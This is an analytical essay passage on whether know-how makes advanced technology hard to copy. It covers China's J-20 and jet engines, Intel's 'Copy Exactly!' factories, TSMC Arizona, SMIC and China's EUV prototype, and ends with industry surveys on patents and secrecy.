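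The same planning system produced the Tu-4 on schedule. Stalin could give one aircraft priority over almost everything else for two years, and Beria could threaten anyone who delivered a part late. That approach suited a fixed design with a known list of parts. But chipmakers had to find a new process every few years and keep improving it, and they depended on suppliers who had to do the same. A shortage of tacit skill probably slowed Soviet chipmakers, since Malin's team spent years learning its 300 operations. But factories also gain skill by producing in volume and correcting their mistakes, and Soviet chip factories had too little capacity and incentive to do either.

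## Chinese fighter jets and the limits of stolen designs

China has had far more help in matching American stealth fighters than Soviet engineers had when they took apart a B-29. Its hackers stole design files, it got access to a crashed American stealth aircraft, and Russia sold it fighters and engines. Yet Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that China had gained surprisingly little from all this. They were challenging a common assumption among international relations scholars that a rising state can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. They think this was true around 1900 but is much less true now because weapons have become so complex.

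### How complexity could make copying harder

By one estimate, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster. The F-4 Phantom had 1,000 lines of code in 1958, the F-22 stealth fighter had 1.7 million in 2006, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015.

The number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts, because a fault can arise wherever two parts affect each other. An aircraft with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

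The number of parts doesn't fully explain why fighter jets are hard to copy, since the B-29 had about 105,000 and Soviet engineers copied it in under two years. Precision also matters. On a stealth aircraft, three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make it visible to radar.

A copier therefore needs laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. In the early twentieth century a country could take much of this from civilian industry. Rolls-Royce, then a carmaker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Modern weapons need more specialised equipment. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. A country that lacks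 such a machine can get round the problem by buying one abroad.

They also argue that the knowledge itself has become harder to steal. Designers choose between many options by experience and trial, and the drawings seldom record their reasons. The knowledge is also spread across large organisations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so one defector could supply only a fraction of what they knew.

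Some of their examples fit this argument poorly. They cite Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, to show that even full access to blueprints may not be enough, but the American government had kept few records of how to make it. The growth of software doesn't by itself make knowledge more tacit, because code is explicit and a thief can copy it exactly. Experience would matter if the thief had to adapt the code to an aircraft with different sensors and controls.

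### The Dreadnought and the J-20

Their main evidence is a comparison between two rising powers. In 1906, Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought*, which had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and the head of its navy had obstructed turbine research because he feared the cost of better ships. Yet Germany matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

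China took almost as long to develop a stealth fighter as the United States had, even though China's task seemed easier. Its economy grew about thirtyfold between 1991 and 2017, its military spending grew about tenfold, and it had no serious enemy on land. It began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. The Americans had spent about twenty years developing the F-22.

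China did save some money on the J-20. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million per aircraft, against $143 million for an F-22. They describe this as a saving of 14 to 20 percent, though their figures give 16 to 30 percent. Making the F-22 again would have been expensive even for the United States, which stopped production in 2011. A later study estimated that restarting would cost $10 billion, equal to a quarter of the cost of buying 194 aircraft. That sum would presumably have paid for tools and suppliers as well as for relearning skills.

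The comparison with Germany is imperfect because the two countries started from very different positions. The German steelmaker Krupp already made better armour than the British, and Germany's chemical industry helped the country make better propellant for its guns. In the 1990s, the only combat aircraft China had experience of producing were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Its rapid growth afterwards partly reflects how poor it had been. China would probably have needed many years to build a modern aircraft industry even if stealth fighters had been much simpler.

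Japan is a better test of whether complexity makes fighter jets hard to copy, because it was rich, led the world in several high technologies, and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. But the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16 was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much. Some of the extra cost may have come from Japan building so few.

### What China stole and bought

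According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers entered the Pentagon's servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs and blueprints of American stealth fighters. China also examined an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999 and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies.

Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that stolen designs may be out of date, may leave out how to produce a material, and may contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. He added that it was still much better to have them.

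The dates of the thefts also limit what the J-20 can show about stolen designs. China had been working on the aircraft for almost a decade before the first theft, and had a prototype on the runway before the last. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) cites a 1985 CIA estimate that stolen Western technology could save up to five years on a Soviet weapons project in its early stages, but only up to two years on an advanced one. If that applied to China, the files arrived too late to save the J-20 much time, though they might have helped a later aircraft more.

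Much of the help was legal. Russia licensed China to build its Su-27 fighter and sent experts to train Chinese workers. In 2004 China broke the agreement and began producing its own version, the J-11. At one point, the Chinese engines in these aircraft reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's engines. Around 2010 China was still importing Russian engines for its J-11 and J-10 fighters, according to a document published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Early J-20 prototypes also flew with Russian engines.

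### Why owning an engine is not enough

China could take these Russian engines apart but could not make equally good ones. In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes air, fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas drives a turbine that turns the compressor. Hotter gas gives an engine of the same size more thrust. In a modern fighter, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because cooler air flows through channels inside them and out through tiny holes, and because a thin ceramic coating insulates the metal.

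The blades also spin so fast that they slowly stretch. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it tends to fail along the boundaries between them. Manufacturers therefore cast each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy. They pour the molten alloy into a ceramic mould and lower the mould slowly out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from one end. A narrow, twisting passage at that end lets only one crystal grow into the blade.

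A copier can cut a blade open, measure its channels, analyse its alloy and confirm that it is a single crystal, but can't tell from it exactly how fast the mould left the furnace or how many other blades the manufacturer had to scrap. Similarly, two coatings with the same composition may last for very different times if the factories prepared the metal differently. Soviet engineers had likewise been able to draw American chips accurately long before they could mass-produce them.

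Gilli and Gilli note that a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can significantly affect how well it works with the rest of the engine. In the interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli's examples of tiny mistakes with catastrophic results included impurities in cast turbine blades and cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter.

Many engine faults appear only after long use. For example, a coating that peels after 300 hours will pass a 100-hour test. When an engine fails, engineers must work out which of many possible errors caused it, make new parts and start running the engine again. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. In 2015, the advanced engine intended for the J-20 exploded during a ground test. Three years later, an anonymous source said engineers still had not found the main reason for its problems.

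Gilli and Gilli show that China struggled despite having money and specimens, so missing know-how is a likely cause. They cannot show how much of that know-how was tacit and how much was written down somewhere, as furnace settings can be.

### Whether second place is good enough

The journal that had published the article then ran a debate about it, titled *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The article had disputed earlier work by Michael Horowitz, one of the two critics. He had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that militaries might increasingly be able to "loot" technology as it came to depend more on commercial industry.

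Robert Farley, another critic, questioned measuring China against the United States. He said China trailed the United States in stealth but was ahead of every other country. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, that second place may be worth little because radars keep improving, and an aircraft that is almost stealthy enough may still be detected. They added that stealth had spread slowly. A Soviet physicist had published the theory behind it in 1962, and about thirty years had passed since the F-117 entered service, yet no country besides the United States had a fighter equal to the F-22.

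This is a good answer if one J-20 meets one F-22 and everything else is equal. A war would also depend on numbers, missiles, bases and tactics. The Gillis accepted that tactics and electronic warfare could partly make up for worse technology, as Serbia had shown in 1999. But they argued that China was trying to beat the United States with the same kind of technology. They gave less attention to numbers, which was more reasonable when China had only about fifty J-20s.

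Parity with American fighters is a sensible test of whether China had reproduced American know-how, but a fighter can fall short of parity and still be a useful weapon. One with weaker engines, for example, could threaten the tanker aircraft that American fighters depend on.

It is also unclear whether China was trying to copy the F-22. Unlike the F-22, the J-20 has canards, small wings ahead of the main ones. Gilli and Gilli say that these make the aircraft easier to detect from the front, and treat them as a sign of poor design. But China may have wanted something different from its aircraft, as Britain did when it changed the design of its first atomic bomb. If so, some of the twenty years that the J-20 took went into developing a new fighter.

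Chinese policy has mixed copying with original work. Cheung and colleagues describe a strategy of importing foreign technology, learning how it works, and modifying it or combining it with Chinese technology. They consider these transfers, and China's growing ability to use them, the main reason its defence industry has improved. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of China's current military capabilities to this strategy, but notes that China was doing more original research and that advanced technologies were still hard to copy.

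China also gained skills from foreign companies. According to USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, a transfer of skills improved manufacturing quality, and foreign investment was China's largest source of technology. This supports the view that know-how spreads through people and practice. It also means that a rival country can acquire know-how legally, through the factories that foreign companies set up there.

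### Chinese fighters in 2025 and 2026

The J-20 no longer depends on Russian engines. China showed a version with its own engines in 2021 and now builds most J-20s with the Chinese WS-10C. China originally wanted the more powerful WS-15, which should let the aircraft cruise faster than sound without burning extra fuel in the exhaust, as the F-22 has done since 2005.

The WS-15 is still rarely seen. A prototype of the J-20A, an upgraded J-20, reportedly flew with two of them in 2023. But the J-20As rehearsing for China's main air show on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10 series engines, according to *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026). The strongest versions of those engines reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, while the target for the WS-15 was 40,000. Newdick suggests that the new engine may still have problems, or that China may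 consider the older one good enough. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese commentator who said on state television that the J-20's Chinese engines already allow supersonic cruising, but he did not say which engine he meant.

Production has grown very quickly. The British think tank RUSI estimates that China was building about 20 J-20s a year in 2020 and about 120 a year by late 2025. In RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published in January 2026, the analyst Justin Bronk expects about 1,000 to be in service by 2030. Andreas Rupprecht, who has followed Chinese military aircraft for many years, believes that China had received around 500 by mid-2026, according to Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*

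These rough counts are based largely on serial numbers and satellite images, and they don't always agree. Some defence publications reported at least 200 J-20s in late 2022, while Janes counted only about 195 in mid-2024. But all the counts show rapid growth. The United States has 185 F-22s, with 143 assigned to combat units. It also has many F-35s, and The Aviationist (2025) put its whole stealth fleet at roughly 600 aircraft.

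China has also begun producing a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in land and carrier versions. It has launched one by catapult from its carrier *Fujian*, becoming the second country with a carrier-based stealth fighter, according to *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026). Two more advanced designs, which Western analysts call the J-36 and the J-50, are flying as prototypes. Trevithick (2026) found in *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* that engineers were still refining the J-36 in September 2026.

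Bronk calls the first J-20s relatively immature and the J-20A technologically mature. He concludes that the threat from Chinese air power is at a fundamentally different level than in 2020. He also thinks Chinese pilots have improved considerably, partly because experienced former Western aircrew have been training them. Balestrieri still rates them below American crews. In Li's article, another Chinese expert goes further than Bronk, saying the J-20 marks China's move from following the leading air forces to joining them. None of these analysts can measure how well the J-20 would hide from American radar, so the number of J-20s is much better established than their quality.

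### A barrier or a slower clock

Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and time, not that it would never catch up. This has held up fairly well. China took about twenty years to field its first stealth fighter, and it is further behind in engines. The F-22 entered service 21 years ago with an engine comparable to China's WS-15, but it is still unclear how many WS-15s are in service.

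Their pessimism about the J-20 has held up less well. They wrote that China had rushed the aircraft into service with unreliable engines and that it was not yet fully operational. Seven years later, China had perhaps ten times as many J-20s, with Chinese engines that were good enough for mass production. For the aircraft as a whole, the difficulty of copying therefore seems to have delayed China rather than stopped it. The best engines come closer to a barrier, though China has avoided much of the disadvantage by using Russian engines first and then less powerful Chinese ones.

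China also had an advantage over Soviet computer engineers, who fell further behind because American chips kept improving. The United States stopped building the F-22 in 2011, so for fifteen years China has been trying to match an aircraft that changed only through upgrades. The F-35 has more advanced software than the F-22, but American fighters have improved much more slowly than chips did.

China took a long time to produce the J-20 partly because it had to build laboratories, train engineers and find suppliers, and it won't have to repeat all of that for its next aircraft. If the main obstacle was the lack of an industrial base, the J-35 and J-36 should take much less than twenty years. If each new design needs its own tacit knowledge, China will save less time, and the engines will probably be finished last.

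## Know-how in advanced chipmaking

China could buy Russian jet engines but not the factories that made them. Chipmakers can buy most of a factory, because a few specialised suppliers sell the same machines to all of them unless governments forbid it. Companies with identical machines still get very different results, so chipmaking is a better case than jet engines for seeing what know-how contributes.

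### Hundreds of steps that affect each other

To make each layer of a chip, a factory coats the wafer with a thin film, prints a pattern on it with light (lithography) and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers and more than a thousand steps, which take about three months. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, 37 percent of the chips would survive. Cutting the loss at each step to one in ten thousand would raise the survival rate to 90 percent.

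Engineers can't perfect the steps of chipmaking one at a time, because the steps affect each other. If a film is slightly too thick, the usual etching time won't cut through it, but etching for longer may damage the layer below. Air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water, which used to hardly matter, now affect the result. At Intel, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode once had a catastrophic effect, much as the length of an electrical lead did in the TEA laser.

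A chip may fail its final test weeks after the step that ruined it, so engineers have to work backwards to find the cause. A ring of failed chips near the wafer's edge might come from an uneven flow of gas, and a line of them from a scratch. Software finds many of these patterns, but an experienced engineer knows which of twenty possible causes to check first. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has a department in Arizona for reducing defects, according to its job advertisement *YED*.

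The simplest formula for yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a chip:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the yield, D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip in square centimetres. For a chip of one square centimetre, a D of 0.5 gives a yield of about 61 percent, and a D of 0.1 gives about 90 percent. The difference is much greater for large chips. At eight square centimetres, roughly the size of the largest AI chips, the yield would be under 2 percent with a D of 0.5 and 45 percent with a D of 0.1. Real defects tend to cluster, and designers include spare circuits, so actual yields for large chips are higher than this. But a factory that makes phone chips at a reasonable cost may still waste most of its wafers when it tries to make AI chips.

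Defects and costs usually fall as a factory gains experience. Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share r each time the producer's total output doubles. After n doublings, the cost is:

C = C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose a company's chips cost $100 each when it has made a million of them, and the cost falls by 20 percent each time its total output doubles, which is about the rate economists have found for memory chips. Each chip then costs $80 at two million, $64 at four million and about $51 at eight million. A newcomer that has made its first million pays almost twice as much per chip as a leader that has made eight million.

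Costs also fall when machines improve or orders get larger, so not all of the decline comes from skill. The newcomer may be able to start partway down the learning curve by hiring the leader's engineers.

### Why Intel copied whole factories

Intel had trouble copying its own factories. Around 1990 it would develop a process on one production line and then let other factories adapt it, for example by using newer machines. Each factory then had to solve many of the same problems again. In one generation of chips, a reliability fault delayed a new factory by three months, and matching the original yields took about a year.

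Intel then introduced a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Its engineers had to duplicate everything that might affect the process, including the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. An engineer who could get the right pressure with a different pump still had to use the original kind. In a talk published by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, the executive who imposed the policy recalled that 21 colleagues could vote on it but that the executive had 22 votes. Eventually the factories had the same paint and tiles.

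The engineers checked the copy at four levels: inputs such as gases and temperatures, the result of each step, small test circuits, and the finished chips. If something did not match, they had to find the cause instead of adjusting another setting to compensate. When one factory had a subtle fault in its metal wiring, they traced it in only a week to a typing error in the settings, because so little else was different. New factories began to match the original yields from their first wafers.

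Intel already had written specifications, but nobody knew every detail they should have included. Copying everything let its engineers pass on what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge without identifying it. This required complete access to a working factory, the same suppliers, and engineers from both sites who inspected each other's lines, none of which a rival would have had.

The policy's success also suggests that much of the missing knowledge consisted of measurable details rather than personal skill. The length of a hose, for example, is easy to measure once somebody thinks of measuring it.

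Intel kept the approach for decades. Around 2020, it was still transferring new processes identically from a central development factory, according to Intel's *Manufacturing Capital*. Intel did improve its processes in production, but every factory had to adopt an improvement at the same time. Shang-Yi Chiang, who used to run research and development at TSMC, overstated the policy when he described it as a rule against changing anything once a process reached manufacturing, in an oral history quoted in Nenni's *How TSMC Beat Intel*.

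### TSMC in Arizona

In 2020 TSMC announced that it would build a factory in Arizona. It had the documents, the money and access to the machines, and it could send as many of its own people as American visas allowed. This should have been one of the easiest cases of copying a chip factory.

In July 2023 TSMC postponed mass production at its Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers who knew how to install chipmaking equipment, and the company sent hundreds of people from Taiwan to help (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). TSMC was seeking faster visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers, according to Fortune (2023), while some 12,000 people were already working on the site each day.

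Aaron Butler, a local union leader, rejected this explanation. He said Arizona's workers were fully qualified and TSMC wanted an excuse to bring in cheaper labour, according to FTV News' *TSMC under fire for blaming Arizona delays on skills deficit*. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, and TSMC reached an agreement with the construction unions at the end of 2023. Even if Liu was right, a lack of skill in installing machines delayed the factory before anyone there had tried to make a chip.

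Once the machines were in place, progress was quick. The factory made its first trial wafers in April 2024. That October, the president of TSMC's American business said that its yield was about 4 percent better than at comparable sites in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. High-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, so the delay was shorter than TSMC had announced. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that yield and defect density in Arizona were "almost equal to Taiwan". Both comparisons come from TSMC, which does not publish the yields behind them. But the Arizona business earned a profit of NT$17.3 billion (roughly $540 million) in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, which would be difficult with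 poor yields.

About half of the factory's roughly 2,200 employees at the end of 2024 had come from Taiwan, according to a New York Times report cited by 9to5Mac, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill American workers had learned and how much the workers from Taiwan had brought with them. The process was also old by TSMC's standards. The company had been making chips of this family in Taiwan since 2020 and had already found and fixed most of the problems.

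TSMC's factory in Japan offers a rough comparison. The company began building it about a year after breaking ground in Arizona, and both factories reached volume production in late 2024. The Japanese factory makes older and simpler chips, but its speed suggests that construction, permits and labour relations explain a good part of the delay in Arizona.

TSMC is now repeating the exercise on a larger scale, and has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the company was due to start moving equipment into a second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and into a third in September 2027. TSMC expects the second factory to reach high-volume production in the second half of 2027. Staffing remains a concern. One of the company's chief operating officers has spoken of a gap in managing talent abroad,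 according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*.

### SMIC and the engineers it hired

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had to get its know-how from TSMC, which did not want to share it. Richard Chang, who had run a Taiwanese chipmaker that TSMC bought, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000. In December 2003 TSMC sued SMIC in California, alleging that it had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and had asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying that SMIC had broken the agreement and was still using its secrets. A jury found for TSMC in November 2009. SMIC settled by paying another $200 million and giving TSMC a stake in the company, and Chang resigned.

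SMIC therefore had both people and documents from TSMC, but it remained well behind. It began producing 14-nanometre chips only in late 2019, about four years after TSMC started on the equivalent generation. (A lower number means a more advanced process. These labels once referred to the size of a transistor part but are now closer to brand names.) The documents SMIC obtained described processes that TSMC was already replacing, and SMIC had less money to develop new ones.

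SMIC's most important recruit was Liang Mong-song. He was a senior researcher at TSMC until 2009 and later worked for its Korean rival, Samsung. TSMC sued him for passing on secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. In October 2017 he became SMIC's joint chief executive.

SMIC started 14-nanometre production two years later. In a resignation letter leaked in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and about 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in three years, work that would normally take ten or more. He was upset that SMIC had appointed Chiang, his former boss at TSMC, as vice-chairman without consulting him, but he stayed in the end. He had every reason to emphasise his own role, but other companies examined SMIC's chips and found that a 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin had been on sale since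 about 2021, which broadly supports his timetable. In 2023, Huawei used a more complex 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in a phone.

As one manager, Liang can't have supplied all the skill. His engineers had already spent years making older chips, and the Chinese state was investing heavily. But he could tell the engineers which approaches had worked elsewhere, and he knew from experience how to turn a laboratory process into a production line. Such knowledge is very useful to a company that already has machines and staff.

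SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can print very fine patterns in a single exposure. It had ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never allowed the manufacturer to deliver it. SMIC instead used older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines to print the finest layers in several exposures, each aligned with the last to within a few nanometres. TSMC had made its own first 7-nanometre chips this way, so SMIC knew it was possible.

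The method adds many steps, and each can create defects. If the extra steps doubled the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2, the yield of a six-square-centimetre chip would fall from 55 percent to 30 percent under the formula above. SMIC does not publish its yields, but in February 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips, which SMIC makes, were working, up from 20 percent a year earlier. SMIC's engineers are doing a harder job than TSMC's with worse machines, so a low yield does not show that they are less skilled. The rise in yield over the year does suggest that they were learning quickly.

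SMIC's newest process, N+3, appeared in a Huawei phone at the end of 2025. Xie Zhifeng, one of SMIC's founders, has said that Chinese chips now perform like 7- and 5-nanometre ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). If N+3 is equivalent to 5 nanometres, which is doubtful, SMIC reached that generation five years after TSMC. It was about four years behind at 14 nanometres and three at 7. TSMC has since moved on to 2 nanometres.

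SMIC's sales look much stronger than its technology. Its quarterly revenue first passed $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue reached $3.19 billion the next quarter, with 90.8 percent coming from customers in China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Most of this revenue comes from older kinds of chip. James also points out that American sanctions have given SMIC a captive market, because many Chinese companies cannot buy their AI chips elsewhere. A company with a captive market can sell chips that would otherwise be too expensive to compete with TSMC's.

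### What ASML and its suppliers know

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and directs it with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and each one takes months to make.

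*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers and that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. That is about as many parts as a B-29 had, but an EUV machine leaves much less room for substitutes. A mirror that is even slightly the wrong shape would blur the pattern on every chip. No single company knows how to make all the parts. ASML's engineers know how to combine the mirrors with the other parts, for example, but depend on Zeiss's employees for the know-how to polish them.

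ASML built its first working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2001, but chips made with EUV machines went on sale only in 2019. The basic idea was proven long before the light source was bright enough and the machines were reliable enough for a factory.

### The Chinese EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled almost a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus.

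The project recruited Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, and gave them false names to use at work. Since 2019 China had been offering chip experts abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Another recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology. His team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. ASML has struggled to stop former employees from using what they know. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against one accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and went on working in Beijing with government support.

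According to Reuters' sources, reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The project also had parts to study, some salvaged from older ASML machines and others bought second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart and reassembling them while a camera filmed each graduate's desk. The footage could help others learn from the graduates' trial and error, though managers might also have wanted to watch for leaks.

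The veterans could not supply everything. The sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because researchers had trouble getting mirrors like those from Zeiss. A Chinese institute had made optics that were good enough for the machine to run but still needed a lot of work. One would expect this if know-how is spread across companies, because engineers who leave ASML take little of Zeiss's skill with them.

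The prototype had still made no chips in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company said 90 percent of it was Chinese, but *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimated that it was three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use at least 250 watts, and a weaker source means each wafer takes longer. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reached a similar conclusion a week later.

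The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues expect Chinese companies to produce EUV machines on a commercial scale only in the late 2030s. These dates are compatible, because a prototype that can make a few chips is still far from a commercial product. If China took the 18 years that ASML needed to get from its prototype to commercial chips, it would finish in 2043, or in 2034 at twice ASML's speed. China knows which approach worked and has ASML's parts to study, but it can't buy freely from ASML's suppliers.

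Chinese companies are further along with the older DUV machines. In 2026 they began producing a type similar to those SMIC uses for its finest layers, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). James reports a target of about five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. Low and colleagues had predicted commercial-scale production of this type in the mid-2030s, and five machines a year would not contradict that prediction.

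### Whether know-how or equipment holds SMIC back

SMIC's history suggests that equipment is now a tighter limit than know-how. After hiring Liang, SMIC advanced quickly and narrowed its lag behind TSMC for as long as its DUV machines were good enough. The lag seems to have widened again at 5 nanometres, where TSMC was using EUV and SMIC could not. Liang wrote in his resignation letter that SMIC had started on the hardest parts of its 5- and 3-nanometre processes and was only waiting for an EUV machine to begin full development. Liu (2026) argues in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that older machines and new methods can achieve only so much. The evidence is only a few dates, and each generation is harder than the last, so SMIC might have slowed down anyway.

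Intel and Samsung can both buy EUV machines, but their experience suggests that having the equipment is not enough. Intel's 10-nanometre process was about three years late, even though the company had plenty of money and some of the industry's most experienced engineers. Samsung was among the first to use EUV in production, yet it has reportedly had persistent trouble with yields on its most advanced chips. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new process now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume, and that there are "no shortcuts". He repeated this when an analyst asked about Intel and Samsung, so he was partly reassuring investors, but the two companies' records support him. SMIC would probably need several years to use EUV machines well even if ASML could deliver them immediately.

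The export controls also restrict know-how. Since October 2022, American rules have barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and equipment suppliers withdrew staff who had been helping Chinese factories install and maintain their machines. SMIC lost some of the people it had been learning from along with its access to new equipment, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two losses.

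The ban on EUV machines also works only because nobody in China can yet build one. SMIC therefore lacks equipment, while the Chinese companies trying to build the machines largely lack know-how. Hiring has helped both. At SMIC, a few experienced people could direct a large staff who already had working machines. In Shenzhen, former ASML engineers have built a machine that emits EUV light, but they have not been able to replace the suppliers they relied on at ASML.

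## What companies say protects their inventions

Atomic bombs, stealth fighters and EUV machines have attracted so much study partly because they are hard to copy, so they can't show how well know-how protects more ordinary technology. Economists have tried to find out by surveying research managers across whole industries. In most industries, managers thought patents gave fairly weak protection and being first gave much better protection. But they also thought a few rivals could copy most inventions within three years, usually for less than the original had cost.

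### The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys

The best-known survey, usually called the Yale survey, dates from 1983. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) analysed answers from 650 senior research managers in 130 American manufacturing industries in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. They asked managers what was typical of their industry, not their own company, so that nobody had to reveal company policy. The managers rated several ways of protecting new products and new manufacturing processes from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

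For processes, lead time scored 5.1 and patents 3.5. For products, good sales and service scored highest, at 5.6, and patents scored 4.3. The managers' main complaint about patents was that competitors could legally "invent around" them by getting the same result in a slightly different way. They thought secrecy worked better for processes than for products, presumably because a company can keep a process inside its factory, but buyers can take its products apart.

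Drugs were the main exception, with product patents scoring 6.5, compared with 3.8 in aircraft and 3.4 in computers. Levin and colleagues suggest this is because a court can easily check whether two molecules are identical, but would find it much harder to tell whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) describes a similar survey that economists at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere ran in 1994. They received answers from 1,478 industrial laboratories and used 1,165 of them, leaving out the smallest companies. Managers estimated the share of their recent innovations that each method had effectively protected, instead of rating the method out of seven. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because companies often protect one invention in several ways.

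| Method | Yale, products (1–7) | Yale, processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.1 | 5.0 | not asked | not asked |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

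Patents again did badly overall. They protected more than half of new products only in drugs (50.2 percent) and medical equipment (54.7 percent), and in both industries another method protected slightly more. In semiconductors, patents protected 27 percent of new products and secrecy 60 percent. Aerospace companies relied most on lead time and secrecy.

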